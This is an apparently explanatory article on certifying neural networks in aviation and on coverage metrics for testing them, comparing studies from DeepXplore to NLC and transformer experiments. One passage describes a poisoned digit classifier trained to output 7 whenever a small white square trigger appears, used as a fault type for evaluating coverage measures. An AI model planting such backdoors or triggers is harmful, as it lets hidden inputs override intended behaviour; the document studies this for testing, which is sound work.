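Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially refusing learned components at levels A and B, the two most critical, because of limited operational experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. The concept paper limits unsupervised learning to level D at most. Ordinary software at levels C and D doesn't need MC/DC, so the conflict between MC/DC and trained networks doesn't arise yet.

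### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual applications instead of a general framework. It resolves new questions through issue papers, in which it and the applicant record how a particular product will show compliance. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model for which it expects applicants to set requirements and supply evidence. The table lists these characteristics as Bezzecchi and colleagues report them, each with its closest match in EASA's paper.

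| FAA characteristic | Meaning | Closest match in EASA's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | Performance on the test set |
| Behaviour | What the model outputs inside and outside its operational design domain | Requirements-based tests; monitoring of the domain's limits in service |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions | Generalisation bound |
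| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | Indication of confidence with the output |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | Stability |
| Data completeness | Data cover the domain of valid input values | Completeness of the data sets |

The two lists overlap heavily and differ mainly in emphasis, because the FAA is concerned that the draft industry standard concentrates on the development process and gives too little attention to the model that ends up in the aircraft. The FAA's list also has no separate entry for representativeness.

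The stated purpose of the data completeness condition is to define the intended behaviour. The data therefore serve as a specification, and if a region of valid inputs has no data, nobody has specified what the model should do there. Checking for such gaps is more like reviewing a requirements document for missing requirements than measuring what the tests exercised.

Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, took a real network through this process. Its Recommended Cruise Level function, like the network at the start of this section, suggests altitudes to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins gave the FAA a white paper describing the network and its operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and the results of testing against the requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance,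 which the FAA approved as an issue paper that can apply to several types of equipment.

The case shows that a regulator can accept this kind of evidence, but it was about as easy as a case could be. The function only advises a pilot, who decides whether to follow the advice. Collins and the FAA chose it as a trial because it was at level D, where even ordinary software needs no structural coverage, so they did not have to find a substitute for that coverage. The network also replaced an existing algorithm, which provided a better source of expected answers than most learned components have. Cofer, one of the three people reporting the case, works at Collins.

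### The draft standard

The aviation industry usually writes its own standards, and regulators then accept them as a way to comply with their rules. DO-178C was developed this way. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working on an equivalent for machine learning since 2019. The new standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE, follows the same W-shaped process.

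According to the August 2025 slides from SAE International and EUROCAE, which are based on the seventh draft, the first issue of the standard will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers can use it for functions up to level C, but not for those the safety assessment puts at level A or B. It excludes information security and human factors, and leaves reinforcement learning to a later issue.

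The standard is also late. The slides gave a target publication date of June 2026, after a first SAE ballot that produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page lists ED-324 as a draft, with a later target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027. EASA had already worried that the standard would arrive too late to support its rulemaking.

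### Behaviour that nobody asked for

In ordinary avionics software, tests written from the requirements leave some code unexecuted, and reading that code can reveal an unintended function. No step in the W-shaped development process for machine learning provides an equivalent check on a network's weights.

EASA tries to address unintended behaviour through the completeness review in step 8, which it says supports confidence that there is none. The applicant confirms that the test procedures were correct, that they covered every requirement and every pair of domain parameters, and that the stability tests covered the whole domain. These checks are all based on the requirements or the domain, not on the model's units or weights. The review can reveal a forgotten test, but it would not reveal an unwanted response that depends on three parameters at once, or on something that isn't a parameter,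 such as an unusual marking painted beside a runway.

Statistical evidence doesn't fill the gap either. Suppose a network gives a dangerous answer on one input in 100,000. A random test set of 18,400 inputs, large enough for the bound calculated earlier, would have an 83% chance of containing no such input. If the dangerous answer did turn up once, it would add only about 0.005 percentage points to the measured error rate, which is negligible against a target of 1%. An engineer who investigated every error might notice it, but only after a test had happened to hit it. Code coverage, by contrast, drew attention to the debugging command in the queue because no test had hit it.

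The FAA's vocabulary makes the problem harder to see because it defines unintended behaviour as the model's output for inputs outside the operational design domain. A monitor can detect many such inputs in service, and EASA requires systems to be able to do so. Under the FAA's definition, an unwanted response inside the domain would count as intended behaviour and could appear only as an error.

Explainability methods come closest to reading the design. EASA wants them to help show that unintended behaviours are absent. Its examples include images that strongly activate a particular part of a network and maps of the pixels that most influenced an output. EASA calls these examples illustrative and acknowledges that the W-shaped process may not make the inner design of a complex model transparent enough. A map of influential pixels explains an existing output, so it is more useful for investigating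 a strange result than for finding one.

EASA requires applicants who buy a model from a supplier to analyse the functions they will not use and prepare to deactivate them, which resembles the treatment of deactivated code. Suppose a manufacturer buys a network that recognises 80 kinds of object, but the manufacturer needs only two of them. The documentation lists all 80, so engineers can block the other 78 outputs. But it would not list responses that the supplier's training produced by accident.

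## How has implementation coverage been defined for neural networks?

Since one test can run every line of a network's inference code, researchers needed something else to count. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed counting the network's units, which they call neurons. Neuron coverage is the share of units that at least one test drives above a chosen threshold. Write N for the set of units, T for the set of tests, t for the threshold and out(n, x) for the output of unit n on input x. Then

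neuron coverage = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

Neuron coverage was modelled on statement coverage. Earlier work on image networks had suggested that single units often respond to a recognisable feature, such as an edge, a wheel or a nose. A unit that no test activates might therefore represent an untested learned rule. Pei and colleagues checked this on a digit-reading network with 268 units, of which each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 activated units on average, compared with 46 for two images of different digits.

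They also compared neuron coverage with code coverage on 15 networks. Ten randomly chosen inputs gave 100% code coverage on every network, while neuron coverage ranged from 0.3% to 33.1%. A neuron counted as activated if its output exceeded 0.75 after its layer's outputs were rescaled so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. The most active neuron in a rescaled layer therefore always counts as activated, even if its original output is small.

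### Several networks in place of a checker

Coverage only describes the inputs, so DeepXplore also needed a way to recognise wrong answers. Labelling every new test image by hand would be slow and expensive. Pei and colleagues instead gave each input to three networks trained for the same task and looked for disagreements, a method called differential testing. Their five tasks were reading digits, classifying photographs, steering a car, detecting malicious PDF files, and detecting malicious Android apps. In one example, a driving network correctly turned left at a bend, but on a slightly darker copy of the image it turned right, towards the guardrail.

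None of these networks can be assumed correct, unlike the reference model in a processor test. If two networks disagree, someone has to work out which is wrong, and for steering both answers may be acceptable. If all three make the same mistake, the method misses it. Pei and colleagues considered this unlikely because developers usually build and train their networks independently. But their own three driving networks all learned from the same recorded drives, so a situation missing from those recordings was missing from the training data of all three.

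### Searching with gradients

DeepXplore looks for inputs that cause a disagreement and activate new units at the same time. It starts from a "seed" input that all the networks put in the same class, c. It picks one network, j, and one unit, n, that no test has activated yet, and then changes the input to increase

Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ × F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ × out(n, x)

where the sum runs over all the networks except j, and F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c. The first two terms push network j away from the original answer while keeping the others at it. The last term pushes unit n towards its threshold. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these aims.

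To increase the total, the program computes its gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel. It then changes the pixels slightly in the direction of the gradient, and repeats until the networks disagree. Training uses almost the same calculation, but changes the weights instead of the input. Pei and colleagues allowed only plausible changes. In most of the image experiments, the program could only make the whole picture lighter or darker. From 2,000 seeds per network, it found between 789 and 2,000 inputs that caused disagreements.

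Ordinary programs offer no such gradient, so the chip teams described earlier adjust random generators and search by trial. Even in a neural network, the gradient doesn't always help. If a unit replaces negative sums with zero and its sum is well below zero, its output is also zero for all nearby inputs, so its gradient gives the search no direction. This may be one reason Pei and colleagues found some units very hard to activate. They excluded the fully connected layers of the image networks when they measured the time needed to reach 100% coverage.

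Pei and colleagues ran the digit search three times without the coverage term (λ₂ = 0) and three times with it (λ₂ = 1). The term raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point. It also produced images that differed from their seeds by 7% to 30% more, measured by the total change in pixel values, but the search found fewer disagreements (776 instead of 871 in the first run). Pei and colleagues describe the images as more diverse, but a larger change from the seed does not show that the images exposed more kinds of error.

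*Communications of the ACM* printed the DeepXplore paper with a short commentary, *Technical Perspective*, which predicted that later work would improve on DeepXplore's metric but that its framework would last. The framework is to define coverage on the values of the units and then search for inputs that raise it. Most later work follows this pattern.

### Three units and four regions

Pei and colleagues motivate neuron coverage with a network that has one unit for "nose" and another for "red", and that mistakes a clown's red nose for a car. Random photographs would rarely activate both units together, but neuron coverage doesn't require them to be activated together either. An ordinary face covers the first unit and a red car covers the second, so tests can cover both without including a clown.

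A network small enough to work by hand has the same weakness. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and has three units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The network's output is h₁ + h₂ + h₃. The units h₁, h₂ and h₃ have values 2, 0 and 1 for the input (2, 0), and 0, 2 and 1 for (0, 2). With a threshold of zero, these two tests together activate all three units, so neuron coverage is 100%.

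The lines x₁ = x₂ and x₁ + x₂ = 1 divide the possible inputs into four regions, and the output follows a different formula in each.

| Region | Active units | Output | Reached by |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | h₁, h₃ | 2x₁ − 1 | (2, 0) |
| x₂ > x₁ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | h₂, h₃ | 2x₂ − 1 | (0, 2) |
| x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ < 1 | h₁ | x₁ − x₂ | No test |
| x₂ > x₁ and x₁ + x₂ < 1 | h₂ | x₂ − x₁ | No test |

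Both tests have h₃ active, so they don't show how the network behaves when h₃ is off. Coverage also depends on the threshold. With rescaled outputs and a threshold of 0.75, h₃ reaches only 0.5 in both tests, and coverage falls to two units out of three.

One could measure coverage by counting the regions themselves. Sun, Huang and colleagues compare this measure to path coverage in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) and consider it computationally intractable. Even the small altitude network could have up to 2^100 regions. Researchers therefore designed later criteria to be stricter than neuron coverage while keeping the number of coverage points manageable.

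### More than on and off

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest output of each unit. They call the range between these values the unit's major function region and everything outside it the corner-case region. In the formulas below, U is the number of units whose output rises above its highest training value in at least one test, and L is the number whose output falls below its lowest training value in at least one test.

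| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Divide each unit's training range into k equal sections; sections reached / (k × \|N\|) |
| Boundary coverage | (U + L) / (2 × \|N\|) |
| Strong-activation coverage | U / \|N\| |
| Top-k coverage | Units that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test / \|N\| |

Multisection coverage requires tests to exercise each unit at many activation levels, rather than past a single threshold. Boundary and strong-activation coverage increase when inputs produce values never seen in training. Top-k coverage compares units within a layer, on the assumption that the most active ones matter most to the result. Ma and colleagues also count top-k patterns, the different combinations of most-active units across all layers. This measure is a plain count, with no total to divide by.

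Suppose the training data for the three-unit network contained all readings from 0 to 2. Then h₁ and h₂ range from 0 to 2, and h₃ ranges from 0 to 3. With k = 2, the tests (2, 0) and (0, 2) reach five of the six sections. The input (2, 2) would reach the sixth, the upper half of h₃'s range. It would also complete top-1 coverage, since neither test makes h₃ the most active unit. Boundary coverage is zero and could never exceed 50% here, because none of these units can output a negative number, which makes three of the six coverage points unreachable.

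The number of tests limits multisection coverage, because one input puts a unit in at most one of its k sections. A set of n tests therefore can't cover more than n/k of the sections. Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 photographs through VGG-19, an image classifier with about 16,000 units, and measured 13.5% coverage with k = 10,000. Any 5,000 photographs could have covered at most 50%.

### An analogue of MC/DC

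All of these measures look at units separately or compare them within a layer. Sun and colleagues wanted to test how one layer affects the next, and took MC/DC as their model. They treat a unit in one layer as a condition and a unit in the next layer as a decision. The "sign" of a unit is positive if its weighted sum is zero or more, and negative otherwise. Two tests cover a pair of units (i, j) in adjacent layers if

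- the sign of i differs between the two tests,
- the sign of every other unit in i's layer stays the same, and
- the sign of j differs between the two tests.

Sign-sign coverage is the fraction of pairs that are covered. The two main layers of the altitude network have 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs between them. The measure is stricter than neuron coverage, because covering any pair (i, j) means that neuron j had a positive sign in one of the two tests.

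Sun and colleagues illustrate the criterion with a small network whose weights they give in full. One input produces first-layer sums of 0.4, 0 and −0.1, and another produces −1, 2 and −1. Only the first unit changes sign. In the next layer, the first unit's sum changes from 0.8 to −14, so the two inputs cover this pair of units.

The example also differs from strict MC/DC, which keeps the other conditions fixed, because here the other units only have to keep their signs. The sum fell to −14 because the second unit rose from 0 to 2 and its connection to the next layer has a weight of −7. Switching off the first unit alone would have lowered the sum from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as positive. The tests therefore cover the pair without showing that the first unit can change the sign of the unit it feeds.

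Three variants replace one or both sign changes with a large enough change in value. For example, value-sign coverage requires j to change sign while every unit in the previous layer keeps the same sign. The engineer has to choose how large the change in value must be.

Sun and colleagues generate tests using the fact that a network of this kind is linear within a region. If they fix which units are on and off, a standard solver can find the smallest input change that produces the sign changes they want. On ten small digit-reading networks, the tests achieved sign-sign coverage of 86.7% to 100%. Between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial examples, in which two nearly identical images receive different labels.

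### Distance from the training data

In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) argue that counting activated units gives too little information about any single input. They record the units' outputs as a list of numbers, called an activation trace, and measure how far a new input's trace is from those of the training data. The larger this distance, the more "surprising" the input.

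One version estimates how common similar traces were in training. It places a small bell-shaped curve, K, on the trace of each of the m training examples and averages their heights at the new trace. With α(x) for the trace of x,

density(x) = (1/m) × Σ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ))
surprise(x) = −log density(x)

The other version is for classifiers and uses distances. Let a be the training example with the nearest trace to x among those the network puts in the same class as x. Let b be the example nearest to a in any other class. Then

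surprise(x) = distance(x, a) / distance(a, b)

If x is 3 units from a, and a is 4 units from b, the surprise is 0.75. A higher value suggests that x is close to the border with another class. This version doesn't suit tasks without classes, such as steering.

To measure surprise coverage, an engineer chooses an upper limit on surprise, divides the range from zero to that limit into equal intervals, and calculates the share of intervals that the tests reach. A good test set should therefore range from familiar inputs to strange ones. Kim and colleagues point out that, unlike structural coverage, surprise coverage has no finite list of targets, because an input can be arbitrarily surprising. A traffic sign, for example, would surprise a network that classifies animals but would be useless as a test. The upper limit is meant to exclude such inputs, and the coverage figure depends on where the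 engineer sets it.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes other ways to use the same recorded values. TensorFuzz counts a new coverage point whenever a trace is far enough from all the earlier ones. DeepCT counts combinations of units within a layer. For each connection, DeepCon multiplies a unit's output by the weight that carries it to the next layer.

### Counting only the units that matter

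A unit can be very active and have almost no influence on the answer. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, therefore select a few influential units before measuring coverage. They take the network's output and divide it among the units of the layer before, then divide each unit's share among the units before that, and so on. If aᵢ is the output of unit i and wᵢₖ is its weight to unit k in the next layer, the share of unit j is

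Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) × Rₖ

In the three-unit network, the input (2, 0) gives an output of 3, of which 2 is attributed to h₁ and 1 to h₃. The units are ranked by the sum of their shares over the training data.

The method then sorts each selected unit's training outputs into clusters of similar values. An algorithm chooses the best-fitting number of clusters, usually two to four in these experiments. Importance-driven coverage is the share of all combinations of clusters across the selected units that the tests reach. Two units with three clusters each give nine combinations. This is the cross-product model from chip verification, built from units instead of requirements. Unlike neuron coverage, it would distinguish "nose" and "red" in the same picture from "nose" and "red" in separate pictures.

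The number of combinations also grows as quickly as in a cross-product model. With 12 selected units, Gerasimou and colleagues had between 4,096 and 69,984 combinations. Each input covers exactly one, so the 10,000 test images in the MNIST digit dataset could cover at most 14% of the larger number. Nobody knows how many of the combinations real inputs could produce. A chip team would use the specification to exclude impossible combinations, but a trained network has no equivalent set of rules.

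### Treating the layer as a whole

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, reject the comparison between units and statements because a unit below the threshold can still affect the output, while a statement that doesn't run has no effect. The activations of units in the same layer also tend to rise and fall together, so counting units one by one misses much of what the layer does.

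Their criterion, NLC (short for NeuraL Coverage), measures how widely the outputs of each layer vary over the tests. It uses the covariance of each pair of units, which is positive if their outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance of a unit with itself is its variance. For a network whose layer l has m_l units,

NLC = Σ_l (1/m_l²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

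For the tests (2, 0) and (0, 2) in the three-unit network, h₁ and h₂ each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is −1, while h₃ doesn't vary. The sum counts the absolute covariance of h₁ and h₂ twice, so the total is 4 and NLC is 4/9, or about 0.44. Adding an input that resembles the earlier ones can lower NLC. When that happens, Yuan and colleagues keep the old value.

NLC doesn't require a threshold or a number of sections. But it isn't a percentage and has no maximum, so it can rank two test sets for the same network but doesn't measure how much remains untested. It isn't strictly coverage as defined for chips and software, because there is no list of items to cover.

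### One test set, many percentages

In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) present a tool that computes several of these measures. The table gives some of their results for two image classifiers, each tested on a standard set of 10,000 images. For the measures based on MC/DC, they used groups of units instead of single units to keep the calculation manageable.

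| Measure | LeNet-1 (digits) | ResNet20 (small photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 31.0% | 99.2% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 23.8% | 14.0% |
| Multisection coverage, k = 10 | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| Multisection coverage, k = 1,000 | 60.2% | 71.2% |
| Boundary coverage | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 5.8% | 24.7% |
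| Value-value coverage | 100% | 99.6% |

The same digit images cover from 1% to 100% of LeNet-1, depending on the measure. For ResNet20, raising one threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 reduces neuron coverage from nearly complete to 14%. Low boundary coverage is expected if the test images resemble the training images, so it isn't necessarily a defect in the tests.

Coverage figures from one study don't necessarily hold in another. Ma and colleagues had measured 43.3% boundary coverage for a LeNet-1 on the same digits, while Usman and colleagues found 0.9%. The two groups probably used differently trained copies of the network and different rules for which units to count. A target such as "90% neuron coverage" would therefore mean little in a standard that didn't also specify these details.

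### A requirement that the network never learned

Suppose the inputs to the three-unit network are readings from two sensors. The specification requires the network to output 0 when a reading is negative, because a negative reading means a broken sensor. For the input (−1, 0), the units give 0, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. This violates the requirement, and the two tests with 100% neuron coverage did not reveal it.

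The stricter measures do little better. The table shows the results of adding (−1, 0) to the other two tests, again with training readings from 0 to 2.

| Measure | (2, 0) and (0, 2) | With (−1, 0) added |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Multisection coverage, k = 2 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Boundary coverage | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Top-1 coverage | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| NLC before keeping the higher value | 0.44 | 0.40 |
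| Regions | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Only the number of regions reached rises, and the harmless input (0, 0.5) would have raised it just as much. Four tests with no negative readings, such as (2, 0), (0, 2), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), reach every region.

The other measures are unaffected because the normal reading (0, 1) also gives unit values of 0, 1 and 0. The broken sensor's reading, (−1, 0), produces the same values, so no measure based on the units' outputs can separate the two. If (0, 1) was in the training data, the distance from (−1, 0) to the nearest training trace is zero. This is a fault of omission, like the missing check in version A of the queue. A functional coverage model with the point "one reading is negative" would have shown a hole from the start.

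### Hollander's objection

Yoav Hollander, who created the chip-testing language e, raised this problem in June 2017, within weeks of DeepXplore's appearance, in Foretellix's *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems*. Hollander welcomed the DeepXplore paper, especially its use of gradients to reach chosen coverage points, but wrote that neuron coverage is implementation coverage and, like code coverage, doesn't help with bugs of omission. Tests could activate every unit of a driving network that was still very faulty because its developer forgot to train it on left-hand traffic, on two cars reaching a stop sign at the same moment, or on buses with people painted on the side.

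Comparing several networks helps only if at least one learned about the missing case. Hollander doubted that this would be enough, since companies rarely have access to their competitors' networks and something like a tsunami might be missing from all the networks. The search is also limited because it makes only small changes to existing pictures, so it can darken a road but can't move the traffic to the other side.

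Hollander had sent these comments to the paper's authors and published their answers in the same post. On neuron coverage they wrote, "We completely agree with your argument", and added that full coverage would give no guarantee about all possible bugs. They were considering an extension called neuron path coverage, analogous to path coverage in software, which Hollander thought might help somewhat. If one unit represented "dog on the road" and another "car on the road", a team could also cover the two together, each without the other, and one after the other. But this would still be implementation coverage, because a network that had never learned about dogs would have no dog unit to combine. Other researchers later defined versions of neuron path coverage, which follow the most influential units from layer to layer, and the same objection applies to them.

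Hollander proposed adding what chip teams already use. Engineers would write their own checks, such as "don't run into other cars", and a list of situations, such as an unprotected left turn, a left turn with a car approaching, and a left turn in the rain. In a later overview, *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, Pei, Wang and colleagues argue that a complete specification of correct driving would amount to recreating a human driver, so their tools instead check partial properties, such as whether the answer stays the same after a small change in lighting. That is a good reason not to wait for a complete specification, but a weaker reason to do without a list of situations, because a team can write down "left turn in the rain" and test it without specifying everything a good driver would do there.

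## Do tests with higher neuron coverage find more faults?

Neuron coverage cannot reveal a situation that a network never learned about. Code coverage has the same limitation, but it still helps programmers choose their next test. Neuron coverage could help in the same way if the tests that raise it also expose more faults. Researchers have been checking this since 2019, and their results depend partly on what they count as a fault.

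### Counting faults in a network

In ordinary software, a fault is a mistake in the code, and a single mistake can make a thousand tests fail. Nobody can identify the mistaken weight in a network, so researchers count wrong answers instead. Most use adversarial inputs, which an attack program makes by slightly altering an ordinary input until the network's answer changes. Some apply everyday changes such as blurring or rotation and count the images the network then gets wrong. Others poison the training data so that the network gives an attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger appears in the input.

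The number of wrong answers can be very different from the number of their causes. If a classifier relies too heavily on texture, blurring 1,000 photographs might produce 1,000 wrong answers, all for the same reason. Mistakes on adversarial inputs may also have little to do with the mistakes a network makes on unaltered inputs in service.

### Early doubts

For the master's thesis *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2019), which led to a conference paper the following year, Harel-Canada built 1,623 test suites for six image classifiers. Each suite started as 100 images, which one of two attack programs altered to make the classifier fail. Harel-Canada gave the attacks an extra term that rewarded even activation across a layer, which tends to raise neuron coverage. Changing the term's weight varied coverage while the number of images stayed the same,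 so suite size could not distort the comparison.

Harel-Canada then calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of images misclassified, for each combination of network, attack and activation threshold. Of the 48 correlations, 20 were positive, 24 were negative and four could not be calculated. Only two were above 0.7, both for the same ten-layer network and attack, with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. With a threshold of 0, the correlation for that network and attack was −0.67.

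The method may explain some of the negative results, because an attack that also has to even out the activations has less freedom to cause a wrong answer. Pei and colleagues had seen a similar trade-off in DeepXplore, where adding the coverage term reduced the number of disagreements found. But the results are still relevant to testers who generate inputs to raise coverage, because those testers face the same trade-off.

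Higher coverage had side effects too. Two suites for the same network had coverage of 28.9% and 33.0%, and by a standard measure the images in the second were 29 times further from the originals. In another case, Harel-Canada found that images of the digit 8 tended to activate more of a network's units than other digits did, so giving every digit some features of an 8 was apparently an easy way to raise coverage. After an attack had raised coverage by about 40%, the network labelled 45% of the images as 8, although only a tenth of them were.

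Other early work raised similar doubts. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites preliminary experiments that found no significant correlation between coverage and either a network's performance or its robustness to attack. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists several critical studies, including *Structural coverage criteria for neural networks could be misleading* (Li, Ma and others, 2019) and a 2020 paper by Yan, Tao and others on the correlation between coverage and model quality.

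Usman and colleagues compared 14 measures on digit classifiers, counting each threshold or number of sections as a separate measure. They took 1,000 ordinary images and replaced up to 10% of them with adversarial ones. Ten of the 14 measures rose as the share of adversarial images increased. Neuron coverage rose at only one of its four thresholds.

The measures did worse on a poisoned network. Its training set had 60,000 images, and 600 of them carried a small white square that the network learned to classify as a 7. When Usman and colleagues added images with the square to the test set, five measures rose and four fell. Neuron coverage did not rise at any threshold. Accuracy fell from 98.5% to 89.6%, so anyone with the correct labels would have noticed the problem without measuring coverage.

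These counts show whether a measure rose, but not by how much. The adversarial images also contained strong noise, which changed pixels by up to 30% of their range, so the measures may have risen because the images were unusual rather than because the network got them wrong.

In one comparison, Usman and colleagues used only unaltered images. They made sets of 800 images, with between one and ten different digits in each set, and 11 of the 14 coverage measures were highest for the set with all ten. But the classifier was 97.0% accurate on the one-digit set and 96.6% accurate on the ten-digit set, so the set with higher coverage exposed hardly any more mistakes.

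### The case for NLC

The most favourable results come from Yuan and colleagues, who designed NLC, the measure of how widely the outputs of each layer vary. They first tested whether NLC could distinguish a varied test set from a repetitive one, by comparing 10,000 real test images with sets made by copying 100 images and adding a little random noise to each copy. The table shows how much each set increased coverage beyond that of the training data, for one classifier of small photographs.

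| Test set | Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 (percentage points) | NLC |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real images | 2.15 | 1.03 |
| 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 4.54 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 2.52 | 0.05 |

Neuron coverage was highest for the largest set, although that set contained only 100 different pictures. NLC was highest for the real images, and it gave the same ranking for all six image classifiers tested and for a network that classified film reviews. Most older measures depended mainly on the number of inputs.

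Yuan and colleagues then compared the real test images with adversarial images made from the training data. On the same classifier, NLC rose by 1.0 for the test images and by 22.9 for the images from one of the attacks. Neuron coverage rose less for the adversarial images than for the test images. Boundary coverage, which counts outputs outside the range seen in training, rose sharply for the adversarial images.

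Coverage could rise in response to errors or to the noise that causes them. To separate the two, Yuan and colleagues added attack noise to 1,000 test images without changing the classifier's answers. With one type of noise, these images raised boundary coverage by more than all 10,000 ordinary test images had. NLC rose by at most 0.2 on this classifier, so it seems less sensitive to noise that causes no errors. However, the control is incomplete because it used 1,000 images, while the adversarial sets contained more than 49,000.

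The last experiment used coverage to guide a search for errors. A program started with 1,000 images, applied changes such as blurring, rotation and higher contrast, and kept each changed image that raised the chosen coverage measure. The table gives the number of kept images that the classifier got wrong.

| Measure guiding the search | Small photographs (CIFAR10) | Large photographs (ImageNet) |
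|---|---|---|
| None | 4,730 of 10,000 | 6,448 of 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 of 1,817 | 3,309 of 4,157 |
| Boundary coverage | 8 of 10 | 5 of 6 |
| NLC | 8,716 of 10,000 | 9,975 of 10,000 |

The search guided by NLC also produced more natural images, as measured by two standard scores, and more varied errors. On ImageNet, the wrong answers it found covered 732 of the 1,000 categories, compared with 595 for the unguided search.

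This is a large advantage, but the guided program could try up to 50 changes to an image before one raised coverage, while the unguided program kept its first attempt. The results therefore don't show which method finds more errors for the same computing time. The unguided program also skipped a check on how far an image had changed, which may have made its images look less natural.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) re-examined NLC with their own experiments in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. They object that adding a test can lower NLC and that the result depends on the order of the tests. They also question the rankings that Yuan and colleagues treated as correct. Two of the five researchers who re-examined NLC had earlier designed surprise coverage, a competing measure that did poorly in Yuan and colleagues' comparison.

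The problem with order appears even in a layer with a single unit, where NLC is the variance of that unit's outputs. Suppose three tests give outputs of 0, 2 and 1, in that order. After two tests NLC is 1. The third would lower it to 0.67, so under Yuan and colleagues' rule it stays at 1. If the same tests run in the order 0, 1, 2, NLC rises to 0.25 and ends at 0.67, so a team could raise its score by 50% by switching to the first order.

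### Language models

Most of these experiments used image classifiers, but Ren and colleagues tested transformers, the type of network used for language models. They used six models (ALBERT, BERT, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-2 and Llama) with between 12 million and 7 billion weights. They trained the models further for tasks such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and also tested translation and summarisation.

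They measured neuron coverage, multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong-activation coverage and NLC, with and without the rule that keeps the higher value. They also measured causality-aware coverage, the share of connections between units where one unit influences the other, according to the test data. Using several thresholds and numbers of sections gave 11 settings. In each classification experiment, they applied these settings to three models or types of model, giving 33 combinations.

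A language model calculates an output for each unit at every token in a text. Ren and colleagues averaged these outputs over the whole text before measuring coverage, so the measures could miss a strong but brief response. For example, if a unit's output was 10 for one token and 0 for the other 99, its average would be only 0.1.

#### Errors or just new inputs?

Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly. They made two altered versions of each, one that left the model's answer unchanged and one that changed it. In one example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" did not change the answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" caused a wrong one. The two altered sets were the same size, unlike in Yuan and colleagues' control.

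The table shows how many percentage points each set added to coverage for decoder-only models, the type that includes GPT-2 and Llama.

| Measure | Harmless changes | Changes that cause errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Multisection coverage, k = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong-activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

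Boundary coverage rose by more than 20 points in both cases, so nearly all of the increase came from adding unfamiliar text. Ren and colleagues report that errors added an average of 0.32 percentage points of coverage across all the combinations. Their results section also gives 0.28, and the entries in their table average about 0.23, but the conclusion is the same with any of these figures.

The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 33 combinations, so the measures respond slightly to errors. An exception was neuron coverage in decoder-only models, which rose about twice as much for errors as for harmless changes. In the other two types of model, neuron coverage rose by only 0.2 points more for errors. NLC showed no significant difference in any type of model, with or without its updating rule.

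#### Variety and balance

The measures worked better for identifying varied test sets. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 real inputs with two sets, one larger than the other, made by repeatedly altering a small sample of those inputs. They expected coverage to be highest for the real inputs, then for the larger altered set, then for the smaller one. This order held in 26 of the 33 classification combinations and in 18 of the 22 for translation and summarisation.

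NLC was among the least reliable measures here, although it had ranked the sets correctly every time in Yuan and colleagues' similar test. Without its updating rule, it always scored the real inputs highest but usually ranked the two altered sets in the wrong order. The older measures did much better than they had on images. One possible reason is that noise in an image changes every pixel, while a misspelling changes a few tokens and affects an average over the whole text less.

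Ren and colleagues also compared the coverage of 2,500 inputs from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 divided equally between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of the 33 combinations. This has little practical value for labelled inputs, because anyone can check the class balance by counting the labels, but it could help with unlabelled inputs.

#### Guided searches

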